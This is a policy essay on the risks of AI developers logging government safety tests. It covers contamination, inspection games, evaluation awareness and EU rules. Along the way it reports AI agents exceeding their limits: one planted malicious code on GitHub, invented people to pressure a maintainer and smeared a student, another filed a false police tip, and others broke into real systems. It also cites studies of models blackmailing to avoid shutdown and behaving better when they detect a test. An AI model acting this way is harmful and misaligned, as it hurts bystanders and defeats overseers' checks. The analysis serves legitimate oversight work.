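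The log also doesn't show which results would alarm the tester. UK AISI wants to define in advance which results would cross a threshold for severe risk, and it prepares draft reports before it starts work on a new model. These documents do not have to pass through the developer's servers, so a developer may know that its model succeeded 14 times out of 20 without knowing whether the tester's threshold was 10 or 18.

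A developer also cannot see in its own log how other companies' models performed. Governments publish some comparisons, such as a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI that compared the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 with those of leading US models, but others may stay private. In the July 2026 test, UK AISI identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the permitted scope, and only two involved an OpenAI model. In one of the two, the model reused an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI's records might have contained the token, but they probably didn't show that a competitor's model had put it there.

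The developer's log also does not include the tester's later advice to ministers. That advice may combine the test results with intelligence about who might misuse the model, and the log would not contain that intelligence either.

### Classified knowledge in prompts

Government testers can draw on knowledge that private evaluators do not have. UK AISI says detailed work on risks often requires "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors". CAISI gets regular feedback from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several US agencies. People with security clearances who write prompts may disclose some of what they know, even if they copy nothing from a classified document.

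The Food Office's instruction to check the temperature first, for example, reveals to the developer that the tester already suspects the cause. In a weapons test, a similar hint could reveal that the government considers one technique workable or one step especially difficult. An expert who corrects the model during a conversation discloses even more, because the correction confirms which answer is right. Questions that might be harmless individually can also be revealing as a set. If they all concern one obscure method, a reader could infer that the government has a reason to worry about it.

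A developer's staff may not have clearance to know these things, and its ordinary logs may be on systems the government has not approved for secrets. UK AISI wrote in its first-year account that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security. A tester could therefore carefully leave a sensitive detail out of its report even though the developer's log already contained it in a prompt.

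Neither body describes such a disclosure in these statements, so the argument is based on how tests work, not on a known leak. Testers can reduce the risk by testing a related but less dangerous ability. UK AISI says it may do this when testing the real ability would itself be hazardous, and the substitute can also hide what the experts know. But testers then have to show that success on the less dangerous task predicts success on the dangerous one. They could also run sensitive tests on government-controlled machines, as CAISI's agreements may allow.

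### What UK AISI and CAISI say about secrecy

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published that February, UK AISI said it kept the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It also said it would publish only some of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It did not say who might manipulate the tests or how, but its later request for non-logging guarantees pointed more clearly to developers.

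UK AISI has since published much more about its general methods, including its testing software and its approach to elicitation. The international network's guidance of July 2026 also tells evaluators to document their methods so that others can judge whether a test was fair. It recommends secrecy only for a test's questions, answers or both, to prevent contamination, in which a model is trained on test items or close copies and scores higher without becoming more capable in general. The current British position therefore seems to be that the general approach can be public while the test items stay secret, though UK AISI does not appear to have formally replaced its broader statement of 2024.

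CAISI has said less. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST mentioned information-sharing and product improvements but did not say whether CAISI keeps its methods from developers or limits what they may log. The US belongs to the network, so the network's advice on private test items is the best available guide to the American position, but it is meant for outside evaluators and does not bind CAISI.

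Developers want testers to disclose more about their methods. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the tools the model could use, the methods of elicitation and the resources available, a list it takes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The request is fair, since a company cannot judge a claim that its model is dangerous without knowing how the tester reached it. A tester could meet most of the request without revealing any of its questions. Elicitation is harder to disclose, because a precise description of how the tester got past a model's refusals may be as sensitive as the questions.

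### What testers choose to share

Developers are supposed to learn from government tests. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes UK AISI as saying that one purpose of its work is "to help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems". OpenAI says that testing by UK AISI and CAISI, including work on its safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements. To fix a weakness, a company needs to know which attack worked and should preferably have an example of it.

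Cooperation has sometimes gone much further. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, according to eWeek's September 2026 article *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company would probably have learned a good deal about the testers' methods from that much contact, even without any log. The article reports that Anthropic later released another model, Mythos 5.1, without giving UK AISI access first.

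UK AISI noticed the problem in the July 2026 test on 28 July, through its own security monitoring, and told OpenAI on 3 August. The information it shared was enough for OpenAI to publish an outline of the task, the settings and the two actions its model had taken. The public account does not include the full prompts or the model's other runs. A complete log would have contained both, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.

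Some outside evaluators share almost everything. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its own experts reviewed model outputs after receiving "all analyses, raw data, and evaluation materials" from external testers. For those tests, a developer's log would add little beyond timing and failed drafts. But the company paid these testers, and a government tester may agree to different terms.

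*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, is at the opposite extreme. Its creators run the private part of the test themselves on other people's models and give the model's operator only overall scores, without the images, prompts or results for individual questions. The operator's servers still have to process every private image, so the creators require the operator to promise not to inspect the material, train on it, or keep anything beyond the temporary logs needed to run the service. An operator that broke this promise by keeping the material would have all the items that the creators had left out of their report.

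## How a developer could use those records to prepare for later tests

With a saved log of a government test, a developer could repair the flaw the tester found, fix only the cases the tester tried, let the test items into a later model's training data, or learn to recognise the tester. Any of these can raise the next score, but only a repair also makes the model safer on questions the tester never asked. The tester can't tell from a better score which of these the developer did, so it needs other evidence.

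### Repairing a flaw

Suppose a tester gets a model to help with a break-in by claiming that the network's owner has agreed to it. The developer can see from the log which wording worked. If engineers find that the model accepts any claim of permission, they can retrain it to look for other signs that the request is genuine. It should then resist many false claims that the tester did not try. Developers have good reason to study test records for this purpose. Anthropic, for example, said it planned to assess the transcripts of an incident in UK AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5.

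Whether an improvement extends beyond the tested cases depends partly on how the developer trains the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods at Anthropic, using scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and sees an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such scenarios.

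The most efficient method used training examples unlike the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself faces no temptation. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) of these conversations reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

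The model trained on advice also did best on a separate set of automated audits covering a wider range of misconduct. A tester should look for this kind of evidence, because the improvement appeared in situations unlike the training data. However, the experiments used older and smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods work as models get larger.

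### Fixing only what the tester checks

Kutasov and colleagues had first tried training on cases like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

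Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on the separate audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had used it for the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

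Anthropic had designed this test itself, so it did not need anyone's log. But its method suggests that a developer could prepare for a government test with only part of a log. A model can turn a few dozen logged questions into thousands of similar ones, and training on those could raise the score even if the tester never repeated a question.

Kutasov and colleagues think narrow training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting past a model's safeguards. But it makes test results misleading when the tester checks a few examples of a wider problem and treats the result as evidence about the rest.

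A simple example shows how much foreknowledge can distort such a result. Suppose a model has twelve hazards, each a different way it could help an attacker. Before release, the developer has time to fix three and the tester has time to check three. In this example, checking a hazard always reveals it unless the developer has fixed it.

Suppose the developer fixes three of twelve hazards and the tester checks three, each choosing independently and at random. There are 220 ways to choose three hazards from twelve, so the chance that all three checked hazards have been fixed is 1 in 220. Otherwise, the tester finds at least one problem. If the developer knows from an earlier log which three the tester will check, it can fix those and pass every time, though nine hazards remain unfixed in both cases.

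Without that knowledge, the developer would have to fix far more hazards to be reasonably confident of passing. Fixing ten of the twelve would give it a 55% chance, and fixing eleven would give it a 75% chance. Not knowing what will be tested therefore gives the developer a reason to fix hazards that the tester will never have time to check.

### What inspection games add

Mathematicians have studied such problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch violations by a party that wants to hide them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these models, including ones in which the inspected party can manipulate the data that the inspector relies on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how likely audits of an organisation's data handling are to catch a fault. If an auditor checks 8 of 20 controls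 and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it checks, its chance of catching a particular faulty control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%.

That calculation works only if the organisation cannot predict which eight controls the auditor will choose. If it knows the auditor will check the same eight every year, it can neglect the other twelve with no chance of detection, however many audits take place.

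*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which the inspected party can count the inspector's visits and so knows how many remain. The inspector does better by committing in advance to a fixed probability of inspecting in each period. The other party then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. The inspector can announce these probabilities, but it must not reveal the outcome of the random draw before the inspection.

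*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) includes a simulated organisation that reports a figure to a regulator in each of twelve rounds. It reports honestly in rounds that it knows the regulator will audit, and adds five percentage points in the others. The audits found no discrepancies when the organisation knew the schedule, but they did find some when the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept the choice private. Burnat and Davidson assumed the organisation would behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often real companies do.

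A log of past tests helps a developer predict later ones only to the extent that the tester repeats itself. Even a complete record of the last test reveals little about the next if the tester draws new hazards at random each time. The developer can predict much more if the tester keeps returning to the same three hazards because they are the most serious or because it has good questions about them.

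Telling the inspected party what to expect can also make sense. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares exams with police patrols. If there are very few police and nobody knows where they are, drivers may decide to risk speeding everywhere. If the police announce which roads they will patrol, drivers will at least slow down on those. With enough police, or high enough fines, secrecy works better because drivers then slow down everywhere.

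His reasoning also applies to the twelve hazards. If the tester secretly picks three at random to check, each has a one-in-four chance of being checked. Suppose that fixing a hazard costs the developer $1 million, and that being caught with it costs $3 million. The expected cost of leaving it alone is $750,000, so a developer that cares only about money fixes nothing. If the tester announces which three it will check, the developer fixes those three. But if being caught costs $5 million, the expected cost of leaving a hazard alone is $1.25 million, and the developer fixes all twelve when it doesn't know which will be checked.

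A government with weak powers and a small budget might therefore do better to publish some of its tests. A tester that publishes its questions knows that a pass covers only those questions. But if the developer learned them from a log, the tester may still believe the test was secret and report that the model is safe more generally.

### Training on the test items

Contamination can raise a score with even less benefit to the public, because the model may just learn the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists common ways test items enter training data. Developers collect internet text that includes the test's files or pages discussing its questions, or they train on practice questions that closely resemble the test's. Some deliberately include test items to improve a published score.

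A government's unpublished test questions should not be on the internet, so they are more likely to enter training data through a developer's own logs. A developer could contaminate the data deliberately by writing safe or correct answers to the logged prompts and adding both to the training data. Contamination could also be accidental. A security team might save suspicious requests to improve a filter and later give them to the people training the next model. If nobody had marked the requests that came from a government tester, those people would not know they were training on a test.

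If a tester reuses a question bank, a developer that keeps the logs can collect more of it with each round. Suppose the tester draws 200 items at random from a bank of 1,000 for each round. An item has an 80% chance of being left out of any one round, so its chance of being left out of five rounds in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After five rounds, the developer would have about 67% of the bank in its logs.

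Suppose also that the developer trains on every item it has seen, and that its model then answers 98% of those items safely. The model still answers 70% of unseen items safely. Its expected score in the next round is 0.67 × 98% + 0.33 × 70%, or about 89%.

| Rounds the developer has logged | Share of the bank it has seen | Expected score in the next round | Safe answers to unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
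| 0 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 76% | 70% |
| 2 | 36% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 49% | 84% | 70% |
| 4 | 59% | 87% | 70% |
| 5 | 67% | 89% | 70% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 70% |

This would look like steady progress to a tester who saw only the scores. If the pass mark were 85%, the model would be expected to pass from the fifth test onwards, although it would still answer three in ten new questions unsafely.

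The tester can expose the problem by giving the model 100 previously used items and 100 new ones. The model would answer about 98 of the old items safely but only about 70 of the new ones. Chance would rarely change that 28-point gap by more than about ten points. Detecting a smaller gap takes more items. If the true scores were 80% and 70%, the tester would need about 300 items of each kind to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

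Fresh items also cost money. A tester that never reused a question would exhaust this bank after five rounds and then need 200 new questions for each round. The new questions would also have to be as difficult as the old ones, or a gap could simply mean that they were harder.

### Experiments with leaked questions

The 28-point gap is invented, but measured gaps can be similar in size. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed results from 74 small models that other researchers had trained under known conditions, mostly on leaked test questions. It compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions, then subtracted the gap found in a clean model. Models trained on the leaked questions gained about 19 percentage points on the original wording, and a single pass through the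 questions gave a gain of about 6 points. Two control models, trained only on legitimate practice material, gained nothing.

Subtracting the clean model's gap was essential. On one of the four tests, models that had never seen the questions still scored about 21 points lower on the reworded versions, because rewording had made the questions harder. A government tester that skipped this step might accuse an honest developer of having trained on the questions.

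Rewording also failed to expose some models that had seen the test. When the leaked questions were themselves reworded versions, the comparison with the original wording showed no suspicious gain. New questions of the same kind revealed the leak, with a gap of about 33 points, so a tester is better off writing new questions than rephrasing old ones. But Xiao and Cheng warn that a developer could evade the comparison by also training on newly generated variants, and that some later training can hide memorisation.

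Their main, more reassuring finding is that contamination hardly affected the rankings of 47 publicly released models, apparently because the models had benefited to a similar degree. This is less helpful to a government tester, which may want to know whether a model is safe enough to release, not just whether it is safer than its rivals. A developer's private logs could also give it an advantage its rivals lack.

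### A leaderboard whose questions reached developers

The closest real-world equivalent to a log of test questions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question sent to that model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined what a developer could gain from these questions. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, so they could study its records of 197,217 conversations. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting very similar questions, even though the public could ask anything they liked. A government tester with a fixed bank of questions would repeat them more often.

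The researchers then trained three copies of a small model, changing only how much of the training data came from the leaderboard. They tested the copies on 500 questions from the same source and had another AI model compare their answers with a rival model's. The copy trained with no leaderboard data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The extra data did not improve scores on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

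Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, and did not show what would happen on the live leaderboard, where people vote on new questions. That is a good objection about the leaderboard, but a government test with a fixed question bank and an automated grader resembles the experiment more than the live site.

The experiment shows that a developer can improve its score on one kind of test without improving on another. The gains may still have been useful, because a model trained on questions from real users may become better at answering such users, and an academic exam might not detect this.

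Singh and colleagues also point out that a developer can benefit from test data without training on it. It might use the questions to decide which subjects need more training data, or to generate new examples in the same style. A promise not to train on a government's prompts would not cover either use unless worded broadly.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In January 2025, a dispute about a mathematics test showed how access to questions can damage trust in a score even without proof of misuse. The research organisation Epoch AI had created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, with funding from OpenAI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and solutions, except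 for a set of 50 still being completed, for which it would receive only the questions.

Epoch AI staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check this, but the problems with withheld solutions allowed Epoch AI to make the same kind of comparison as in the 1,000-item bank example.

The results do not suggest that OpenAI's access helped its models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, among the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 that OpenAI could see in full and 50% of the 20 it could not. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. For the later GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports corresponding scores of 25% and 55%. On the larger and easier set, that model did better where OpenAI had the solutions, solving 52% of those problems and 42% of the others. Neither difference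 was statistically significant.

This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but it could not rule out a small one. On the easier set, OpenAI had all the questions, including those whose solutions Epoch AI withheld, so the comparison measured only the advantage of having the solutions. Similarly, a developer with a government log often has the questions but not the tester's marks, and it could still write its own answers. The problems were also flawed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of them. OpenAI still had exclusive access to some of the problems after the revision.

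### Recognising testers

A developer could also raise its score by giving testers a safer service than other users, much as Uber treated city officials differently. It might apply a stricter filter to requests from a government account, which it could recognize by name alone. If the tester used an ordinary account to avoid recognition, the developer could try to identify the tester by comparing the wording and timing of new requests with those in past logs.

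A developer can have good reasons to recognise testers. It has to know which requests came from a test to keep them out of its training data and to give testers any special access they need. But the test score becomes misleading when the developer gives testers a different system from the one other users get without saying so.

The model itself may also recognise a test from the text. If it then behaves better than it would with ordinary users, the tester gets a false result even though nobody at the company intended this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in twelve models. The researchers, two of whom worked at UK AISI, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model whether transcripts came from tests.

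Each model's score measured how well it ranked test transcripts above real ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones.

These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked directly, not how often it notices one unprompted or whether it then changes its behaviour. The real conversations came from public collections and may differ from a developer's actual traffic. The models also tended to judge real conversations as more natural when a Claude model had written the answers, so the study partly measured writing style.

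Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond direct questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

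Logs of government tests could plausibly make this worse. If a developer trains a model to behave well on many prompts in one tester's style, the model may learn to associate that style with careful behaviour, even if the developer only wanted to fix the faults the tester found. Private tests are probably harder to recognise than published ones at first, so the logs could remove an advantage the tester had gained through secrecy.

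Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling one of its own tests, which may have helped the model recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. But its training included much else, and the figures do not show which part caused the rise. Li and colleagues also cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which reasoning about tests emerged from training meant only to improve its abilities. Models can evidently learn to recognise tests without government logs.

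A developer could measure how much the logs add by training two copies of a model, one with a tester's old prompts and one without, and comparing how well each recognises new prompts from the same tester. Li and colleagues measured existing models and did not try this experiment.

### The question of documented misuse

None of these cases shows a developer exploiting the logs of a government test. Anthropic trained on imitations of its own test, Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, and OpenAI obtained the FrontierMath problems by paying for them. The concern therefore rests on what a developer could do and on the effects of similar training elsewhere.

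The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no developer has done this. Training happens inside the company, and a model's weights contain no readable list of the examples used to train it. An engineer who reads a log and chooses new training data based on it may leave no record of having done so. Governments keep many test items and results private, so outside researchers cannot check whether a model does suspiciously well on them. Even the tester may see only that a new model has improved, which it would also expect from an honest developer.

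Still, the lack of a known case is some evidence that developers are not deliberately defeating government tests. A programme to do so would probably involve several people, any of whom could report it. Employees did eventually reveal Uber's methods, though more than two years after officials in Portland had encountered them. Accidental contamination is less likely to be revealed this way, because it may happen without anyone knowing.

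Developers also have reasons not to cheat. Their safety staff need to know whether a model is dangerous, and a contaminated test would mislead them as well as the government. Some of these staff took their jobs to reduce the risks. Kutasov and colleagues published the limits of their own company's training method, including its effect on two released models. A company determined to protect its scores would have had little reason to publish this.

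A developer could also lose more from exposure than it gained from a better score. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported in Fortune on accusations arising from the FrontierMath dispute, although the later comparisons found no sign that OpenAI's models had benefited. Concern for reputation restrains a developer more when outsiders can discover misconduct. It does less to stop a developer from quietly training on subjects that happened to appear in a log.

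A developer's incentive to use the logs also depends on what a government can do with a bad result. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that fails a test may face little more than a delay and a difficult conversation with the government. If developers had to pass before release, a few extra points could be worth a great deal of money, and they would be more tempted to use the logs.

Fresh test questions do not depend on the developer's good faith. They remove most of the benefit of memorising old answers and can reveal that a model has memorised them. They are less effective if the developer has trained its model on thousands of questions of the same type, because the model may do well on the fresh ones too. To detect that kind of training, the tester has to change the kind of task as well as the wording, as Anthropic's separate audits did. This change makes it harder to compare the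 new model with older ones.

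## Security reasons for recording tests, and the legal limits on it

A developer would have reasons to record a government's tests even if it never trained on the questions. Government testers often work with the most dangerous version of a model, before its release and with its safeguards off. If a thief takes over a tester's account, or the model harms someone during a test, the records may be the only way to find out what happened. The European Union now restricts such records through a voluntary code and a binding regulation.

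### Stolen accounts and unreleased models

A thief could use a government tester's login to plan an attack on a company's network, or to collect enough answers to train a rival model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert held three workshops on the problem with 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They found no standard procedure for withdrawing access or monitoring its use, so evaluators may keep working logins long after a test ends, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The study relied on expert opinion and did not count thefts. But by late April 2026, unauthorised users had got into the restricted preview system for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Global Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated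 summary.

A developer can detect many account thefts without reading the tester's questions. Suppose a tester normally works from one office in London on weekdays. If its account sends thousands of requests from another country at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the developer can suspend the account and call the tester. The two can also compare request counts. If the developer's meter shows 12,000 requests in a day and the tester's software sent only 10,000, somebody else may have sent the rest.

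These checks would miss a thief who had broken into the tester's network and sent requests from the usual address in office hours. The text of the requests might then be the only clue, for instance if it named a real company as the target when the test used only simulated ones. This is a good argument for letting software examine the content of a test, but a weaker one for letting the developer's staff keep and read it.

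### Disputed results

A developer may also want records in case it disagrees with the tester's findings. It might suspect that a server fault cut some answers short, or that a grader marked a harmless answer as dangerous. They might also disagree about which model the tester had used. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the release candidates, and a flaw in an early version may not exist in the final one. A list of which version answered each request would settle which model was used without recording the text of the requests or answers.

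Settling a dispute over grading requires reading the answers. The tester already has them and can show the developer the disputed ones, but the developer must then trust that the tester's copy is complete and unaltered. This is the developer's best reason to want its own copy. The two could often run the test again instead, but this works less well with agents, which may act differently each time.

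### UK AISI's test of July 2026

In July 2026, a model under test acted against people unconnected to the test. UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for an AI agent to break into. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off.

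An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped every run within an hour. They then scanned the transcripts of the other runs with software and had experts read them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that there were more than 212,000 messages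 in total, or about 1,700 per run.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the malicious code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent responded by trying to discredit him from a second fake account. He probably noticed the code before UK AISI's own alert, because the agent must still have been running when he gave his warning, and UK AISI stopped all the runs soon after the alert.

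UK AISI found the problem from its own records about three days after it began. It acknowledged that the alert came from general network monitoring and that the test itself had no live monitoring. If UK AISI reached Mythos 5 through Anthropic's servers, as testers normally do with a hosted model, those servers processed every command the agent proposed. Anthropic might then have detected the fake identities on the first day by using software to scan that traffic.

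But UK AISI's machines carried out the same commands and held the same text. The delay arose because nobody was reading the record, and a second copy at Anthropic would have helped only if somebody there had read it. UK AISI has since said it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, which should protect outsiders whether or not the developer keeps a log.

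The alert also came from the pattern of the traffic rather than the text of any message. Investigators later needed the text to learn what the agent had done and to whom. The text also revealed that, in a number of runs, a mistake in the test's prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. A developer defending its model would want to know this, and UK AISI published it though no one had asked it to in a public dispute. It added that in some runs the agent had misbehaved even with correct instructions.

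Anthropic and UK AISI later published separate analyses on the same day. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent of UK AISI's own. eWeek reported in September that Anthropic still had to review "AISI's transcripts", which suggests that the company worked at least partly from the tester's copies. If so, a developer can investigate an incident using the tester's records, without having logged the whole test itself.

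The incident still gives developers a reason not to rely on testers alone. UK AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring, according to eWeek. If a company's model attacks a third party's software during someone else's test, the company will reasonably want a way to stop the attack.

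### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had a similar problem in its own tests, and took much longer to notice it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases had minimal impact.

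The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive", but not using forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

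The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had not known about it either, because the email announcing it had gone to a spam folder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

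This is stronger evidence than the July incident for keeping the text of a test. A form sent to a public website looks like ordinary traffic, so a monitor that checked only addresses and volumes would probably have missed it. The length of storage also mattered, because under Anthropic's 30-day rule for business customers, the evidence would have been deleted by 17 August, six weeks before anyone looked.

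Anthropic was testing its own model, though, so no outside inspector's plans were at stake. The case supports requiring whoever runs a test to keep a full record and read it promptly. When a government runs the test, it can bear that duty itself. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

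### Searching old transcripts

Other discoveries in 2026 depended on months-old records. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

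That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

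Without stored transcripts, Anthropic could not have found the January incident seven months later. It also discovered a gap in its own search while preparing records for an outsider. But a search on this scale would be alarming if the transcripts belonged to a government tester. A company could use software to search every stored test for signs of internet access, and the same software could just as easily sort the questions by subject. Similarly, the CIA's duty to protect secrets justified collecting records but not every later search of them.

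### The voluntary EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such duties. The code commits only the companies that sign it.

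Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to having qualified outsiders evaluate these models. A company may skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories also promise not to undermine the integrity of such tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' express permission.

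The word "analysing" makes this stricter than a ban on logs. A safety filter that scans each prompt and then discards it keeps no log, but it does analyse the prompt, as does OpenAI's automated alert system for zero-retention customers. On a literal reading, a signatory needs the evaluators' permission to run either system on a test. Evaluators who want to measure how well a filter works would have to give that permission, because the filter cannot block a prompt without examining it.

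The promise is narrow in other ways. It covers only inputs and outputs, so a developer may still record the account, times and volume of a test, and could probably guess its subject from them. An evaluator can also waive the protection, and one that depends on the developer's goodwill may do so if the developer makes permission to store test runs a condition of access.

It is less certain which government tests the promise covers. Appendix 3.5 is about independent external evaluators whom the developer engages to meet its own commitments. A UK AISI test would probably count if the developer relied on it for that purpose, but a test that a government ran for its own reasons might not.

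Appendix 4 of the code also commits signatories to strong login checks, restrictions on shared accounts, and intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices. Most of this monitoring can work with connection data, but some intrusion-detection tools copy the content of traffic. The drafters allowed one security measure to limit evaluators' access, background checks on people who might reach an unreleased model's weights, but they wrote no such exception for monitoring the content of tests. A signatory whose security tools record that content should therefore ask the evaluators first.

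### The Commission's power to switch off logging

The binding rule protects only the European Commission's own tests. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check whether its provider (the developer that supplies it) obeys the Act when other information is not enough to judge. The Commission may demand access to the model for these evaluations, and the provider must give it. The power is for investigations and does not establish routine testing before release.

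The European Commission adopted the detailed rules on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which is now in force. Article 2(3) allows the Commission to make a provider "disable any logging measures that could track or record the Commission's access" to the model, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

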